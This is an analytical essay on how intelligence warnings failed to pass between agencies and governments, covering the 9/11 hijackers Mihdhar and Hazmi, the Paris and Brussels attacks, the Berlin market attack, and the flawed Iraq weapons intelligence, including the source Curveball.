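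On June 11 Donna took the photographs to New York, where she, Peter and Mary met the *Cole* agents. She wanted to know whether the agents recognized another suspect. The agents asked what else she knew about the pictures. Peter mentioned that Mihdhar had traveled on a Saudi passport, but nobody mentioned the visa. Peter and Mary had both received an e-mail from John that referred to travel to Los Angeles. Peter later said that an analyst had no authority to share CIA information, and Mary said she had not yet studied the subject.

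"Scott", one of the New York agents, remembered an argument in which Donna refused to say more because of the wall. Donna said she had told the agents everything the CIA had given her about the photographs. She had also found the NSA's reports on Mihdhar in a database but withheld them because of their marking. The NSA had sent the same reports to the New York office about 18 months earlier. On August 27, eleven weeks after the meeting, Donna asked for permission to share them.

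### The search in August

Before leaving for the FBI, John had asked the CIA to assign someone to review the Malaysia meeting. The agency chose Mary, who was to do the review in her spare time. On August 21 she found the cables about Hazmi's flight and checked with a customs officer. Mihdhar had left the United States in June 2000 and returned on July 4, 2001, and there was no record of him leaving again. She told investigators that at this point "it all clicks for me".

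She told Donna the next day. On August 24 the State Department put both men on its watchlist. Donna telephoned the New York office to say the search was urgent, but she marked her written request "routine", the lowest of three levels. She also assumed, wrongly, that Hazmi had left the country.

Scott wanted to make the search part of the *Cole* case because more agents could work on a criminal investigation and grand jury subpoenas were quicker to obtain. Donna and her supervisor replied that the information came from intelligence and had to stay with intelligence agents. She said an FBI lawyer agreed, although the lawyer later could not recall the advice. Scott wrote back on August 29 that "someday someone will die".

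The office gave the search to "Richard", who had never run an intelligence investigation. He was busy with another matter and did not start until September 4. He asked immigration officials to look out for Mihdhar but did not tick the box for terrorism. He learned that Mihdhar had not registered at any of six Marriott hotels in New York. He also searched a commercial database without finding Mihdhar or Hazmi, although the FBI found records of Hazmi there after the attacks. On September 10 he drafted a request for the Los Angeles office to check hotel and airline records, and the FBI sent it the next day.

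### The Phoenix memo and Moussaoui

Two other warnings stalled inside the FBI that summer. On July 10, 2001, Kenneth Williams, an agent in Phoenix, wrote a memo suggesting that Osama bin Laden was sending students to American aviation colleges so they could later attack civil aviation. He described four people under investigation and seven associates of one of them. He recommended contacting the schools, consulting other intelligence agencies and seeking access to student visa records.

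The Phoenix agent named six people at headquarters and two in New York on his memo, but the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General found that being named did not ensure that they would read it. The computer system assigned each request to particular employees but did not alert them, so they had to keep checking for new ones. Anyone else named on the memo would find it only by searching for their own name. The system allowed 60 days for a request if the sender set no deadline. The Phoenix office entered the memo on July 27, so the standard deadline would have fallen on September 25. The FBI later acknowledged that it had neither analyzed the memo nor sent it to other agencies before the attacks.

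In August, agents in Minnesota detained Zacarias Moussaoui, a French citizen, after his behavior at a flight school aroused suspicion. They wanted to search his belongings, but they needed either probable cause that he had committed a crime to get a criminal warrant, or a link between him and a foreign power, a term that includes terrorist groups, to get an intelligence warrant. Headquarters told them that information from France did not establish that link. The dispute continued until September 11.

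The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General found no intentional misconduct in the Moussaoui case and concluded that probable cause was unclear. It criticized the FBI for failing to reconsider a criminal warrant and for being too conservative about intelligence warrants. The Radical Fundamentalist Unit at FBI headquarters handled the Moussaoui request, and Williams had named the head of that unit on his memo. That unit could therefore have compared the two cases without help from another agency.

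### Why the warning about Mihdhar stopped

The CIA and FBI had quarreled for decades. In 1970 J. Edgar Hoover broke off direct liaison with the CIA after one of its officers refused to name the FBI agent who had given him information. From 1996 the FBI posted staff to the CIA's Counterterrorist Center, but the bad feeling continued. Eric said he "walked into a buzz saw" when he joined the Bin Laden Unit in 1999, although an earlier posting elsewhere in the center had gone well. The CIA also worried that the FBI would use their joint source in criminal cases.

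A turf explanation fits the CIA's January 2000 warning to the FBI fairly well. The CIA told the FBI about a meeting in Malaysia but left out the visa, which would have given the FBI a reason to open a case at home. Downs would expect an agency to be most guarded where another agency has a claim. But the Bin Laden Unit issued over 1,000 formal reports between July 1999 and September 10, 2001, and sent most of them to the FBI, so if it was protecting its territory, it did so very selectively.

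Legal restrictions explain little of what happened in January 2000. The wall kept intelligence from criminal investigators, but Dwight was trying to send a report from one intelligence service to the intelligence side of another, through the official channel. The law mattered much more in the summer of 2001, but even then officials treated it as stricter than it was. Donna could have asked the NSA for permission in June and would probably have had an answer within a week. Scott agreed afterwards that an intelligence agent could have heard the information while the criminal agents left the room.

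The evidence for overload is better. The CIA Office of Inspector General found that the Bin Laden Unit had an excessive workload and that most of its officers lacked the necessary experience and training. The millennium alert made this worse. Overload could explain why an officer forgot a draft after putting it on hold, or why others skimmed the cables. It does not explain why the draft was put on hold, since Dwight had already done most of the work.

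The strongest explanation for the length of the delay is that nobody took responsibility for the warning. Dwight had written his report, Michelle believed that the FBI had the documents, and Mary thought the subject was Michelle's responsibility. The CIA Office of Inspector General reached a similar conclusion about the watchlist, blaming workload, unclear responsibilities and poor management. It added that nobody had checked whether the FBI received the documents. A few of the unit's officers said such a check should have been routine.

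Some people suspect deliberate concealment. In a 2011 broadcast, Richard Clarke, the White House's former counterterrorism chief, speculated that the CIA had hidden the two men's presence because it hoped to recruit them. George Tenet, then the CIA's director, and two former colleagues rejected this. The suspicious facts are that the report was ordered held, that a false or at least unconfirmed cable followed a few hours later, and that nobody involved remembered either. The Justice Department's investigators also did not find the draft until February 2004, when they noticed its title in a list of documents that FBI detailees had opened.

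But a plan to withhold information from the FBI would have been hard to carry out in a unit where FBI employees could read the cables. Dwight's draft stayed in the system, and in July 2001 John himself asked whether the CIA could formally send the FBI the news about Khallad. The CIA's inspector general found no violation of law and no misconduct. The evidence cannot rule out a private decision by one or two officers, but none of it supports the theory of a recruitment operation.

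### Hindsight and the dots

After the attacks, critics accused the agencies of failing to "connect the dots". Roberta Wohlstetter had given the classic reply in *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962), a study of the Japanese attack in 1941. She argued that the signals of an attack are clear only afterwards, when we know which ones mattered. Beforehand they are mixed with "noise", reports that point elsewhere or to nothing. Analysts therefore face a harder task than a children's dot-to-dot puzzle, which contains only the relevant dots, already numbered.

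Her argument is a good defense of the officials who received the Phoenix memo. Williams marked the memo "routine" because he had no information about a specific attack. He was thinking mainly of graduates who might learn how to sabotage an airplane or where to hide a bomb on one. Donna similarly described the Malaysia photographs as one of a thousand things coming in.

The difficulty of foreseeing the hijackings is a weaker defense of the failure to report the visa, because the FBI clearly should have known when a suspected al Qaeda member could enter the United States, whether or not anyone foresaw an attack. Dwight recognized this on the first day, and Mary and Donna acted on the same kind of information within a day in August 2001. Both FBI supervisors whom James briefed said they would have recognized the visa's importance, though they said so after the attacks, when this was easy to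 believe.

### Would sharing have stopped the attacks?

Sharing the information would have given the FBI a much better chance of finding the two men. They had lived in San Diego under their own names, and the Los Angeles Times' *Hijackers in San Diego Weren't Hiding* reports that several of the men who helped them had already drawn the attention of FBI counterterrorism agents. They obtained driver's licenses, opened bank accounts and took flying lessons, and Hazmi was in the telephone directory. In March 2000 someone called the suspected terrorist facility in the Middle East from their apartment. From May they rented rooms from an FBI informant. The informant's handler said the informant had mentioned two Saudi lodgers named Nawaf and Khalid. The handler said he had asked for their surnames but never got them.

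Watchlisting Mihdhar promptly might have worked even sooner. Ten days passed between Dwight's draft and the flight to Los Angeles, and Mihdhar went through immigration again in July 2001. Border officials could have turned him away, or let him in and told the FBI.

However, the FBI's conduct in August 2001 suggests that it might have wasted an earlier warning too. It knew by then that Mihdhar had recently entered the country, but assigned only one inexperienced agent to find him. If it had been warned in January 2000, it would probably have started searching in New York, where Mihdhar had said he was going, but he was in California. Surveillance might also have shown only two quiet students, and al Qaeda could have replaced them if the FBI had arrested or deported them. According to *Two September 11 Hijackers*, no American agency had specific intelligence about the plot.

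To prevent all the attacks, the FBI would have had to open a serious investigation, find the men, learn enough to act, and either uncover the other hijackers or make al Qaeda call off the operation. If each step had a 60 percent chance of success once the previous one had succeeded, all four would succeed about 13 percent of the time. At 80 percent, they would succeed about 41 percent of the time. These percentages are invented and nobody knows the real ones, but sharing would certainly have stopped the attacks only if all four were close to 100 percent. The CIA Office of Inspector General found no "silver bullet" that would have let the agencies predict or prevent the attacks.

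### Controls for passing a warning

Congress and the president reorganized the agencies after the attacks, but three much smaller controls would have addressed the failures in this case.

The sender should address a warning to one person whose job is to act on it, with a deputy for absences. James briefed two supervisors because he knew them, and Williams listed eight people without making any of them responsible. A detailee can help find the right person, but the agencies should put in writing which messages he must read and what he may pass on.

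The sender should record a warning as passed only after the recipient has acknowledged it, and the record should include the recipient's name and the time. Michelle could not have filled in those details on January 5, and if she had asked for them, she would probably have learned that the report was still on hold. The Bin Laden Unit issued about nine formal reports a week, so a short call to confirm each one would have taken little time.

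Sixty days is too long to delay a report about a man who already has a visa, so the agencies need one time limit for sending the warning and another for answering it. An officer who holds back a report should have to record why, and if he has not released or rejected it within, say, 24 hours, the system should send it to his superior. The recipient of the warning should then have a fixed time to state what he will do, even if that is nothing.

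## Passing warnings across borders: the Paris and Brussels attacks

On November 13, 2015, Islamic State gunmen and suicide bombers killed 130 people in and around Paris. On March 22, 2016, members of the same network bombed Brussels airport and a metro train, killing 32 more. The attackers had moved between Syria, Greece, Belgium and France, so warnings about them had to pass between governments as well as agencies. Nobody could order the French and Belgian police to cooperate the way a US president can order the CIA and FBI to.

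The French and Belgian parliaments both held inquiries. *Rapport fait au nom de la commission d'enquête* (Fenech and Pietrasanta, 2016) reconstructs the French response almost minute by minute. *Enquête parlementaire* (Onkelinx, De Roover and colleagues, 2017) is the final report of the Belgian inquiry, which also examined how the security services were organized.

### The stop near Cambrai

Salah Abdeslam, whose brother was one of the Paris attackers, had rented one of their cars and two of their hotel rooms. After the attacks he called two friends, Mohamed Amri and Hamza Attou, and the three set off for Belgium. French gendarmes stopped them on the way.

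| Time on November 14 | Event | Who knew what |
|---|---|---|
| 4:12 a.m. | Investigators link a black Polo outside the Bataclan concert hall to a rental office in Brussels | They know about the car but not who rented it |
| 9:10 a.m. | Gendarmes near Cambrai stop Abdeslam's car | They know his name and that Belgium has listed him, but nothing about the Polo |
| 9:40 a.m. | The gendarmes let the car go | The French office that handles such listings knows about the stop |
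| 1:50 p.m. | Paris prosecutors learn that Abdeslam rented the Polo | They also learn that day that gendarmes had stopped him |

The listing was in the Schengen Information System (SIS), a database of wanted people and objects that police in 29 countries could search from about half a million terminals. When an officer finds a match, the system displays instructions, which include contacting the national SIRENE bureau. The bureau exchanges further details with the country that made the entry. Belgian police had asked for a "discreet check" on Abdeslam, which meant that officers who found him should note the place, route, car and passengers, and try not to reveal that anyone was interested in him.

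A discreet listing is sensible when police want to learn whom a suspect meets, but it was the wrong instruction on the morning after the attacks. The gendarmes followed it correctly and called the SIRENE bureau, which asked them to send what they had collected. The Local reported that Belgium told France about Abdeslam's jihadist links more than an hour after his release. Pietrasanta, the French inquiry's rapporteur, asked why the file had not mentioned those links. Belgium's federal prosecutor later attributed the release to the discreet listing, according to The Brussels Times' *Belgian journalist unknowingly interviewed Salah Abdeslam right after Paris attacks*.

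A fuller entry would have helped, but so would better use of what the French already knew. They had known about the Brussels rental car for five hours when the gendarmes stopped Abdeslam. They could have told patrols on the roads to Belgium to hold anyone with a Belgian listing until Brussels explained it. This would have delayed some harmless travelers, but it would not have required knowing Abdeslam's name. Police may also have had other chances to stop him. AFP's *Paris attacks suspect got past 3 police checks* cites a source close to the investigation, who quoted Attou as saying that they passed three checks on the way.

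Cooperation improved quickly once both countries were working on the same case. Belgian police arrested Amri and Attou that afternoon, French detectives traveled to Brussels, and a joint investigation team was in place by Monday.

### The report in Mechelen

Abdeslam stayed free for four months. In December 2015 the local police in Mechelen, a city north of Brussels, received information about a relative of his who they had reason to think was radicalized. An officer wrote a report that included a family address in Molenbeek, a district of Brussels. The report stayed in Mechelen and did not reach the federal investigators looking for Abdeslam. On March 18, 2016, police arrested Abdeslam at that address.

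If police had raided the Molenbeek address in December, they might have found only Abdeslam's relatives. He had been using other apartments and had fled from one of them only three days before his arrest. Describing the warning as a report of his hiding place, as people often do, therefore makes the mistake look worse than it was. But investigators who knew about the relative could have watched him or listened to his calls, and might have found Abdeslam before the Brussels bombings.

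The structure of the Belgian police made such a loss more likely. Brussels alone had six local police zones, besides the federal police and the state security service. Belgian security experts said the zones shared little with each other or with the two national services, according to Pulse Kenya's *In Brussels probe into attacks highlights intel sharing failures*. Fifteen years after major police reforms, the Belgian inquiry still complained of "compartmentalisation which blocks comprehensive information management". This is stovepiping between agencies, as in the ferry case. It could happen without a rivalry between Mechelen and Brussels, because the local system let the Mechelen officer file a report without sending it to anyone.

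### The man Turkey sent back

Ibrahim El Bakraoui, one of the airport bombers, was a Belgian on conditional release from a prison sentence for shooting at police. In June 2015 Turkey arrested him near the Syrian border as a suspected foreign fighter. It informed Belgian officials but soon deported him to the Netherlands, where the authorities had no listing for him and let him go.

Each of the three governments knew something different. Turkey knew where it had found him and what it suspected him of. Belgium knew his criminal record and the terms of his release, but treated him as an ordinary criminal. The Dutch knew that a Belgian with a valid passport was arriving on a flight from Turkey, but their government said Turkey had not explained in its notice why he was on the flight.

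Al-Monitor's *Belgium remembers Brussels jihadist attacks 10 years* (2026) reports that after the bombings, President Erdogan said Belgium had ignored the warning, and two Belgian ministers offered to resign. The Belgian inquiry found a failure to follow up on both Ibrahim and his brother Khalid, who bombed the metro. The Times of Israel's *Brussels attacks probe highlights intel sharing failures* reports that the inquiry also recommended posting security liaison officers to some Belgian embassies. But Belgium already had a police liaison officer in Turkey, so another posting would have helped only if someone in Brussels was responsible for acting on the officer's messages.

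France had an informal arrangement with Turkey that dealt with this problem, agreed after Interior Minister Bernard Cazeneuve visited in November 2014. When Turkey caught a French citizen returning from Syria whom France had already flagged, it would detain him briefly while France assessed the danger and prepared to take him into its own justice system. By mid-2016 Turkey had sent 137 French jihadists home under the agreement. That number doesn't show how many others slipped through, but in each of these cases France knew who was coming and why.

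### What states put into the shared databases

France also suffered from poor information sharing between other countries. On October 3, 2015, two men who would later bomb the Stade de France, just north of Paris, registered as refugees on the Greek island of Leros with false Syrian passports. Greek officials caught two of their companions with false papers that day and jailed them until October 28. Austrian police arrested those two companions in Salzburg in December. A foreign intelligence service sent Greece a photograph of all four men together, apparently taken in Syria or Iraq, only after those arrests.

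Pietrasanta argued that the photograph would have let Greece expose the whole team. This is plausible but far from certain. Officials on Leros would have needed the photograph and time to compare it with every arrival, and it is unclear when the foreign service obtained it or understood its importance.

Europe's security services shared this kind of information through two main channels. Domestic intelligence services used the Counter Terrorism Group, an informal group of the EU states' services plus those of Norway and Switzerland. Patrick Calvar, then head of French domestic intelligence, told the French inquiry that its members exchanged names in real time. Police forces used the Schengen Information System (SIS) and Europol's databases. A name could therefore circulate quickly among intelligence services without appearing on a border guard's screen, especially since the service that supplied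 it normally controlled who else could see it.

States entered very little into some police databases before the Paris attacks. More than 3,800 people from the ten most affected European countries had gone to Syria or Iraq by mid-2016, yet member states had entered only 18 foreign fighters in Europol's main information system in 2014. By the end of January 2016 the figure was 1,473. Another Europol database, for suspected travelers, was fuller, with 1,763 confirmed foreign fighters in November 2015, and states added 1,023 in the next four months. Such a fast increase suggests that many states already had the names.

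The French inquiry also noted that five states supplied over 90 percent of the 2015 reports on confirmed fighters in that second database. This is weaker evidence of hoarding, because states with few departing fighters would have few names to report. Sales's argument about incentives still applies, probably more strongly between states than within one, since another state's police may make the arrest.

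France had similar divisions at home. The police, the gendarmerie and the Paris police prefecture each had a local intelligence service under the same interior minister, in addition to the main domestic intelligence agency. The inquiry found that their files were walled off from one another and that coordination units had multiplied. It proposed a common counterterrorism database and a national agency modeled on the American counterterrorism center.

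### Three intervention units in Paris

The police response in Paris also involved more than one institution. France had three elite units for hostage crises. The BRI belonged to the Paris police prefecture and worked only in the capital. RAID belonged to the national police and covered other police areas. The GIGN belonged to the gendarmerie, a military force that polices much of the country outside the cities.

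The police intervention units RAID and the BRI had long been rivals. In January 2015, during the attacks on the newspaper *Charlie Hebdo* and a kosher supermarket, the interior minister firmly told them to work together. Under a joint instruction from 2014, the unit responsible for the territory led, and others could take on tasks under its direction. The head of the national police could also ask for all police intervention units to be placed under RAID's chief. On November 5, 2015, eight days before the November attacks, the heads of RAID and the BRI asked their superiors to let one unit support the other without placing all the units under RAID's chief.

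At 9:40 p.m. on November 13, three gunmen got out of a car at the Bataclan. At 9:57 a senior police officer and his driver, armed with pistols, shot one of them from about 20 meters away. The other two went upstairs, and the mass killing stopped. The first 15 BRI officers arrived at 10:20, and nine from RAID at 10:48.

The GIGN's commander had tried to telephone both unit chiefs at 10:15 p.m. without success. At 10:45 his unit received orders to wait at a barracks near the Place de la Bastille, and by 11:43 it had 45 men there. RAID's chief reached the Bataclan at 11:09. He told the inquiry that he had gone on his own initiative, which the head of the national police denied. He recalled how he and the BRI's chief then divided the building: "I take the bottom, he takes the top." The BRI stormed the upper floor at 12:18 a.m., killed both gunmen and freed all their hostages alive.

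Some members of the inquiry asked whether RAID's chief should have been in command, or whether the GIGN should have joined the assault. Fenech and Pietrasanta rejected both ideas because the BRI was in its own territory, had arrived first and had enough trained officers, and because some forces had to stay in reserve in case of another attack.

The timeline supports the view that rivalry between these units led to few deaths, if any. Most of the killing happened within 17 minutes. Under the GIGN's plan for an immediate assault, its first men needed 15 to 30 minutes to leave their base outside Paris, and the drive that night took about 25 more. Even if the units had agreed completely over territory, the GIGN would not have arrived before 9:57.

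A boundary between police and soldiers may have mattered more. Officers from a local police squad were exchanging fire with a gunman at the Bataclan's emergency exit when four soldiers joined them. One officer asked permission to use the soldiers and said that headquarters replied, "Negative," and told him it was not a war zone. But a soldier told the inquiry that he and his colleagues did not fire because they could not see the gunman. If he was right, permission would have made little difference at that moment, though it might have mattered a minute later.

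### Berlin, December 2016

Germany's sixteen states handle most police work, so a suspect who moves between states also moves between police forces. Anis Amri, a rejected asylum seeker from Tunisia, used several identities and moved between North Rhine-Westphalia and Berlin. Police in North Rhine-Westphalia classed him as dangerous early in 2016. Federal and state agencies discussed him repeatedly at their joint counterterrorism center, but Berlin police stopped watching him months before he drove a truck into a Christmas market in the city that December, killing 12 people.

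This problem differed from the one in Mechelen. The agencies had shared a good deal of information about Amri, and the center brought their representatives together. But the center had no power to take over the case, and each agency could leave a meeting believing that another would deal with him.

### What changed

Europol opened the European Counter Terrorism Centre on January 1, 2016. It grew out of Europol's support for the Paris investigation. French and Belgian police had sent Europol 2.7 terabytes of data for that investigation, including records of 9 million telephone communications, and by March 2016 its analysts had produced 31 reports. The 2016 budget gave the center no new posts, and Europol staff still had to search the Schengen Information System (SIS) by hand, which they did only 741 times in 2015.

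New SIS rules, which the EU adopted in 2018 and brought fully into operation in March 2023, address several of these weaknesses. States must now enter terrorism suspects in the system, although they can withhold an entry that would obstruct an investigation or endanger security. Europol receives information about terrorism-related matches. Police can also request an "inquiry check", in which the officer who finds a person asks him specific questions. At Cambrai, an inquiry check would have had the gendarmes question Abdeslam as well as note his route, but it would not have authorized an arrest.

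Requiring states to enter names cannot ensure that the entries are useful. In 2019 the EU's auditors found that the data in its border-control systems were sometimes incomplete or late. If an alert contained only the fact that a man was suspected of terrorism, an officer who stopped him would be in much the same position as the gendarmes near Cambrai.

In April 2016 the French government adopted a national intervention plan. Under the plan, the nearest suitable unit intervenes in an emergency, regardless of territorial boundaries, and a single commander directs the specialist units at each site. The government also planned new regional branches of RAID and the GIGN. Ordinary police and gendarmes, who will usually arrive first, must try to stop the killing instead of waiting for specialists.

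Pietrasanta welcomed the plan but worried that it might encourage a race to intervene. The office meant to coordinate the units had two employees. Ordinary police officers fired only 90 practice rounds a year, and gendarmes 60. He also thought merging the units deserved study. Cazeneuve replied that the three forces worked, but that a merged force might not because of their differences in culture and legal status. When the inquiry's leaders returned to their proposals in February 2017, they concluded in the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 55* (2017) that the government could do better, and they were still dissatisfied with the reform of intelligence.

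### Were there simply too few investigators?

Some of those involved thought the services' main problem was having too much to do. Patrick Dewael, who chaired the Belgian inquiry, said the services had worked "separately, day and night, to the limit of human capacity", according to The Brussels Times' *More cooperation key in investigation of terrorist attacks in Brussels*. In France, according to *Lutte contre le terrorisme*, the deputy Alain Tourret told the government that the inquiry's work showed the November attacks could not have been prevented, because intelligence services find it very hard to follow people trained to hide their activities.

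Surveillance takes a lot of people. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a service has 200 surveillance officers and needs 20 to follow one suspect around the clock, so it can follow 10 people at a time. If its list contains 500 suspects, one of them dangerous, and it chooses at random, it has a 2 percent chance of following the dangerous one. Doubling the staff raises this to 4 percent. If information from other agencies lets the service narrow the list to 50 without removing the dangerous suspect, the chance rises to 20 percent with the original staff. But sharing can also add names, and if the list grows to 1,000 with no way to rank them, the chance falls to 1 percent.

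The three leads do not all support the staffing explanation. The gendarmes near Cambrai already had Abdeslam in front of them and needed only information. Sending the Mechelen report to Brussels would have taken minutes, although watching the relative would have taken a team. El Bakraoui's case needed an official to connect his arrest with his conditional release, which depended more on who was responsible than on how many people were available. A staff shortage better explains why Belgian police dropped the matter after questioning Abdeslam and his brother before the Paris attacks.

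The Belgian inquiry concluded that failings in the security system caused the country to miss a chance to dismantle the network in time (The Brussels Times, *Belgian terror attacks*). In Dewael's summary, the services had worked well but needed "to work much better together" (AP, 2017).

A later attack suggests that Belgium had not fully solved the problem. In 2022 Tunisia asked it to extradite Abdesalem Lassoued, a Tunisian living there illegally. This time the foreign warning reached an office with the authority to act, the Brussels prosecutor's office, but nobody acted on it. More than a year later, in October 2023, Lassoued shot dead two Swedish football supporters in Brussels. The justice minister resigned. The Comités permanents P et R's *Rapport d'enquête relative à la position d'information de l'Organe de Coordination* records that parliament then asked the bodies that oversee the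 police and intelligence services to examine what each agency had known and to recommend better handling of information, including extradition requests.

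## Checking intelligence before leaders use it: Iraq's weapons

The American and Belgian agencies failed to pass on true reports, but before the invasion of Iraq in March 2003, false ones easily reached the president, Congress and the United Nations. In October 2002 American intelligence agencies stated that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear program, had biological weapons and mobile factories to make them, and probably held 100 to 500 metric tons of chemical weapons. The Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country after the invasion, found no biological weapons and no mobile factories. The only chemical weapons it recovered dated from before the 1991 Gulf War, and it concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear program that year.

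One explanation is that officials who wanted a war went around the analysts and relied on unchecked reports, which is stovepiping in the second sense. Another is that the analysts checked the reports and still got the answer wrong. Both happened, but largely on different subjects. The best-documented bypass concerned Iraq's supposed links with al Qaeda, while the claims about weapons came mostly through the normal channels.

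President Bush appointed a commission in February 2004 to find out what had gone wrong with the intelligence on Iraq's weapons. According to AFIO (2014), he hoped to head off a congressional panel. Charles Robb, a former Democratic senator, and Laurence Silberman, a Republican judge, led the commission. In a letter that the Arms Control Association quotes, they called the agencies "dead wrong in almost all" of their prewar judgments. The Robb-Silberman Commission's *Case Study* (2005) explains how the agencies made these errors.

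### From a source to an estimate

A report from a human source should pass two checks. The agency that collects it checks whether the source has the access he claims, why he is talking and whether a hostile service controls him. Analysts check whether his story is consistent, technically possible and in line with other evidence.

On the biggest questions, the agencies combine their views in a National Intelligence Estimate, which normally takes several months.

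1. The National Intelligence Council defines the question, and one of its officers oversees the research and drafting.
2. The agencies comment on the draft and meet to settle their differences. An agency that still disagrees can write a dissent.
3. Outside readers review the text, followed by the council's managers and a board under the intelligence director.

The agencies had about three weeks to write the October 2002 estimate on Iraq, because a senator asked for it on September 9. They held one long meeting instead of several, and the committee of nuclear experts never met to discuss the most disputed evidence. The Senate Intelligence Committee's chairman had asked for a related estimate in July, but the CIA's congressional office did not tell the officers who would have written it. The Robb-Silberman Commission thought that the rush made the estimate worse but that it did not substantially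 change the conclusions.

### Exiles and the Pentagon policy office

The Iraqi National Congress, an exile group opposed to Saddam Hussein, brought one of its sources to the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's intelligence service. He said Iraq had decided in 1996 to build mobile laboratories for biological weapons. The CIA and a foreign service soon judged him a fabricator, and DIA issued a notice to that effect in May 2002.

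The check had worked, but DIA neither withdrew his report nor attached the notice to it, so analysts had to remember the notice and recognize that the report came from the same man. By July they were using the report again, and it went into the October estimate. Secretary of State Colin Powell then used it in his speech to the UN Security Council on February 5, 2003. A DIA official who knew about the notice attended two meetings on the speech but did not realize that the information came from the fabricator.

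The CIA later concluded that sources connected with the exile group had a "negligible" effect on the agencies' overall assessments. That conclusion does not show how much senior officials learned from exiles by other routes. Journalists described the Pentagon's policy office as one such route, but the official finding against that office concerned a briefing on Iraq and al Qaeda.

Douglas Feith, the undersecretary of defense for policy, ran the office. The National Security Archive (2014) points out that two of its units are easy to confuse. The Policy Counterterrorism Evaluation Group was a small team that reviewed intelligence on links between Iraq and al Qaeda. The Office of Special Plans worked on Iraq policy from September 2002 to June 2003. According to Militarist Monitor's *Office of Special Plans*, the Pentagon's inspector general found that people had come to use that name for Feith's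 whole organization. NHPR's *Senators Discuss Skewed Pre-Invasion Iraq Report*, an NPR story, also attributes the disputed work to the Office of Special Plans.

In 2002 Feith's staff gave three versions of their briefing, one each to Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld, the director of central intelligence, and White House officials including the vice president's chief of staff. One slide described an alleged meeting in Prague between the hijacker Mohammed Atta and an Iraqi intelligence officer as a "known contact". In the White House version, they claimed a "mature, symbiotic relationship" between Iraq and al Qaeda and alleged "fundamental problems" with the intelligence agencies' methods, without giving the agencies a chance to reply.

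Radamisto's *Text Version of DOD IG Report on the Office of Special Plans* (2007), a blogger's transcription, contains the inspector general's findings. After interviewing 75 people, the investigators concluded that the office's actions were "not illegal or unauthorized" but were "inappropriate". They objected that a policy office had started producing intelligence assessments, had not clearly shown where these differed from the agencies' consensus, and had sometimes presented them as intelligence products. The available intelligence did not fully support the assessments' conclusions. The investigators also found that Feith had not misled Congress.

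Feith, in *It was right to ask tough questions about CIA*, replied that the briefing was a lawful critique of the CIA's work. His successor, Eric Edelman, added that Rumsfeld and his deputy had authorized the work and that it was not a formal intelligence assessment, according to The Tech's *Pentagon Investigation Into Handling Of War Intelligence Criticizes Officials*. Feith also made the good point that any critique of the consensus has to differ from it.

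Feith was right that policymakers may question analysts. The Washington Times (2005) reported that Robb and Silberman wanted them to do it more, even at the risk of appearing to politicize intelligence. But the acting inspector general, Thomas Gimble, told senators he objected that the briefing charts included unchecked information without showing that it was disputed. A competing assessment can expose mistakes, as overlap between agencies sometimes does, but readers need to know that it is one. Feith's staff could have met most of Gimble's objection by printing the CIA's view beside their own and showing everyone the same slides.

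### Curveball

The claim about mobile factories rested mainly on an Iraqi chemical engineer code-named Curveball. A foreign intelligence service interviewed him and would not let the Americans question him. It sent its notes to DIA, which distributed almost 100 reports from him between January 2000 and September 2001.

DIA's human intelligence service did nothing to check the source known as Curveball. Its officials saw themselves as a "conduit" and thought analysts should decide whether to believe him. The CIA's analysts found his descriptions detailed and technically plausible, but those qualities could not show that he had seen what he described. Several people had doubts about him before Powell's speech.

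| Date | Warning | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| May 2000 | A Defense Department detailee at the CIA met Curveball, who seemed hungover and spoke excellent English, although the foreign service had said he spoke none | The detailee told CIA officials informally; supervisors received an e-mail about the hangover the day before Powell's speech |
| 2001 | Two foreign services noted that images showed a wall across the route he described for the trucks | Analysts set this aside and speculated that Iraq had put up a temporary wall to deceive them |
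| April 2002 | A second foreign service believed much of his reporting but thought some of his behavior typical of fabricators | CIA analysts saw the message and still trusted his information |
| Autumn 2002 | A representative of the service that handled him said he might be a fabricator, according to the CIA division chief who met the representative | The division chief says he passed this on but thought it was "no big deal" |
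| December 2002 | A CIA operations officer argued that nobody had vetted him | An aide's summary of the meeting played down the doubts |
| January 2003 | A CIA station abroad reported that nobody had been able to verify his information | The information stayed in Powell's speech |

The division chief was calm about the autumn warning because he assumed that the agencies had other good sources and "could not imagine" that Curveball was "it". Analysts knew how much depended on Curveball, but those outside the CIA had not seen the messages about his behavior. The operations officer recalled that when she took her concerns to the head of CIA operations, he told her that analysts should make the judgment. He did not remember the meeting.

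There was also some rivalry. When CIA officers asked in February 2003 about the lack of vetting, a DIA official wrote that the "CIA is up to their old tricks". But DIA had already neglected to vet Curveball for three years, apparently because it did not think vetting him was its job.

The division chief said he had warned John McLaughlin, the CIA's deputy director, before the speech and George Tenet, the director, the night before it. Both denied this. The Robb-Silberman Commission was confident that McLaughlin had heard of doubts in some form, but less sure that he had heard the details. It found that the criticism became less pointed when it was written down and as it moved up the hierarchy. It found no evidence that anyone told Powell about the doubts.

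The CIA finally questioned Curveball in March 2004, and he could not explain the wall. Investigators had also learned that his employer fired him in 1995, the year he claimed the secret program began. He had said he witnessed a fatal accident in 1998, but he was not in Iraq at the time. The CIA thought he had probably lied to get asylum, and found no evidence that the Iraqi National Congress had encouraged him to lie.

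### Three reports or one?

The October estimate cited several sources for its claims about the mobile factories. Besides Curveball's reports, it cited one report each from the exile group's fabricator, a man who took back his story after the war, and a source whose identity a foreign service refused to reveal. A reader could easily have mistaken these reports for solid confirmation.

The difference between confirmation and repetition is large. Suppose a leader thinks the factories are as likely to exist as not, so the odds are 1 to 1. She then receives a report that is three times as likely to arrive if they exist as if they do not. The report triples the odds to 3 to 1, a probability of 75 percent.

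If three such reports come from independent sources, the odds become

3 × 3 × 3 = 27 to 1,

which is 27/28, or about 96 percent. If one man supplied all three and was only repeating himself, the second and third add nothing, and she should stay at 75 percent.

The difference also matters when a source turns out to be a liar. If she learns that one of the three independent sources would have told the same story whether or not it was true, she can ignore his report and still have odds of 9 to 1, a probability of 90 percent. If the liar was her only source, she is back at 50 percent.

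CIA reports usually gave analysts no way to tell whether a series of reports came from one source or several. Leaders had the same problem with the President's Daily Brief, the short articles that the agencies give the president each morning. Frequent articles on one subject could look like growing evidence even when they all drew on the same source. Foreign intelligence services also shared reports without revealing who had supplied them, so their agreement about Iraq was weaker evidence than it appeared.

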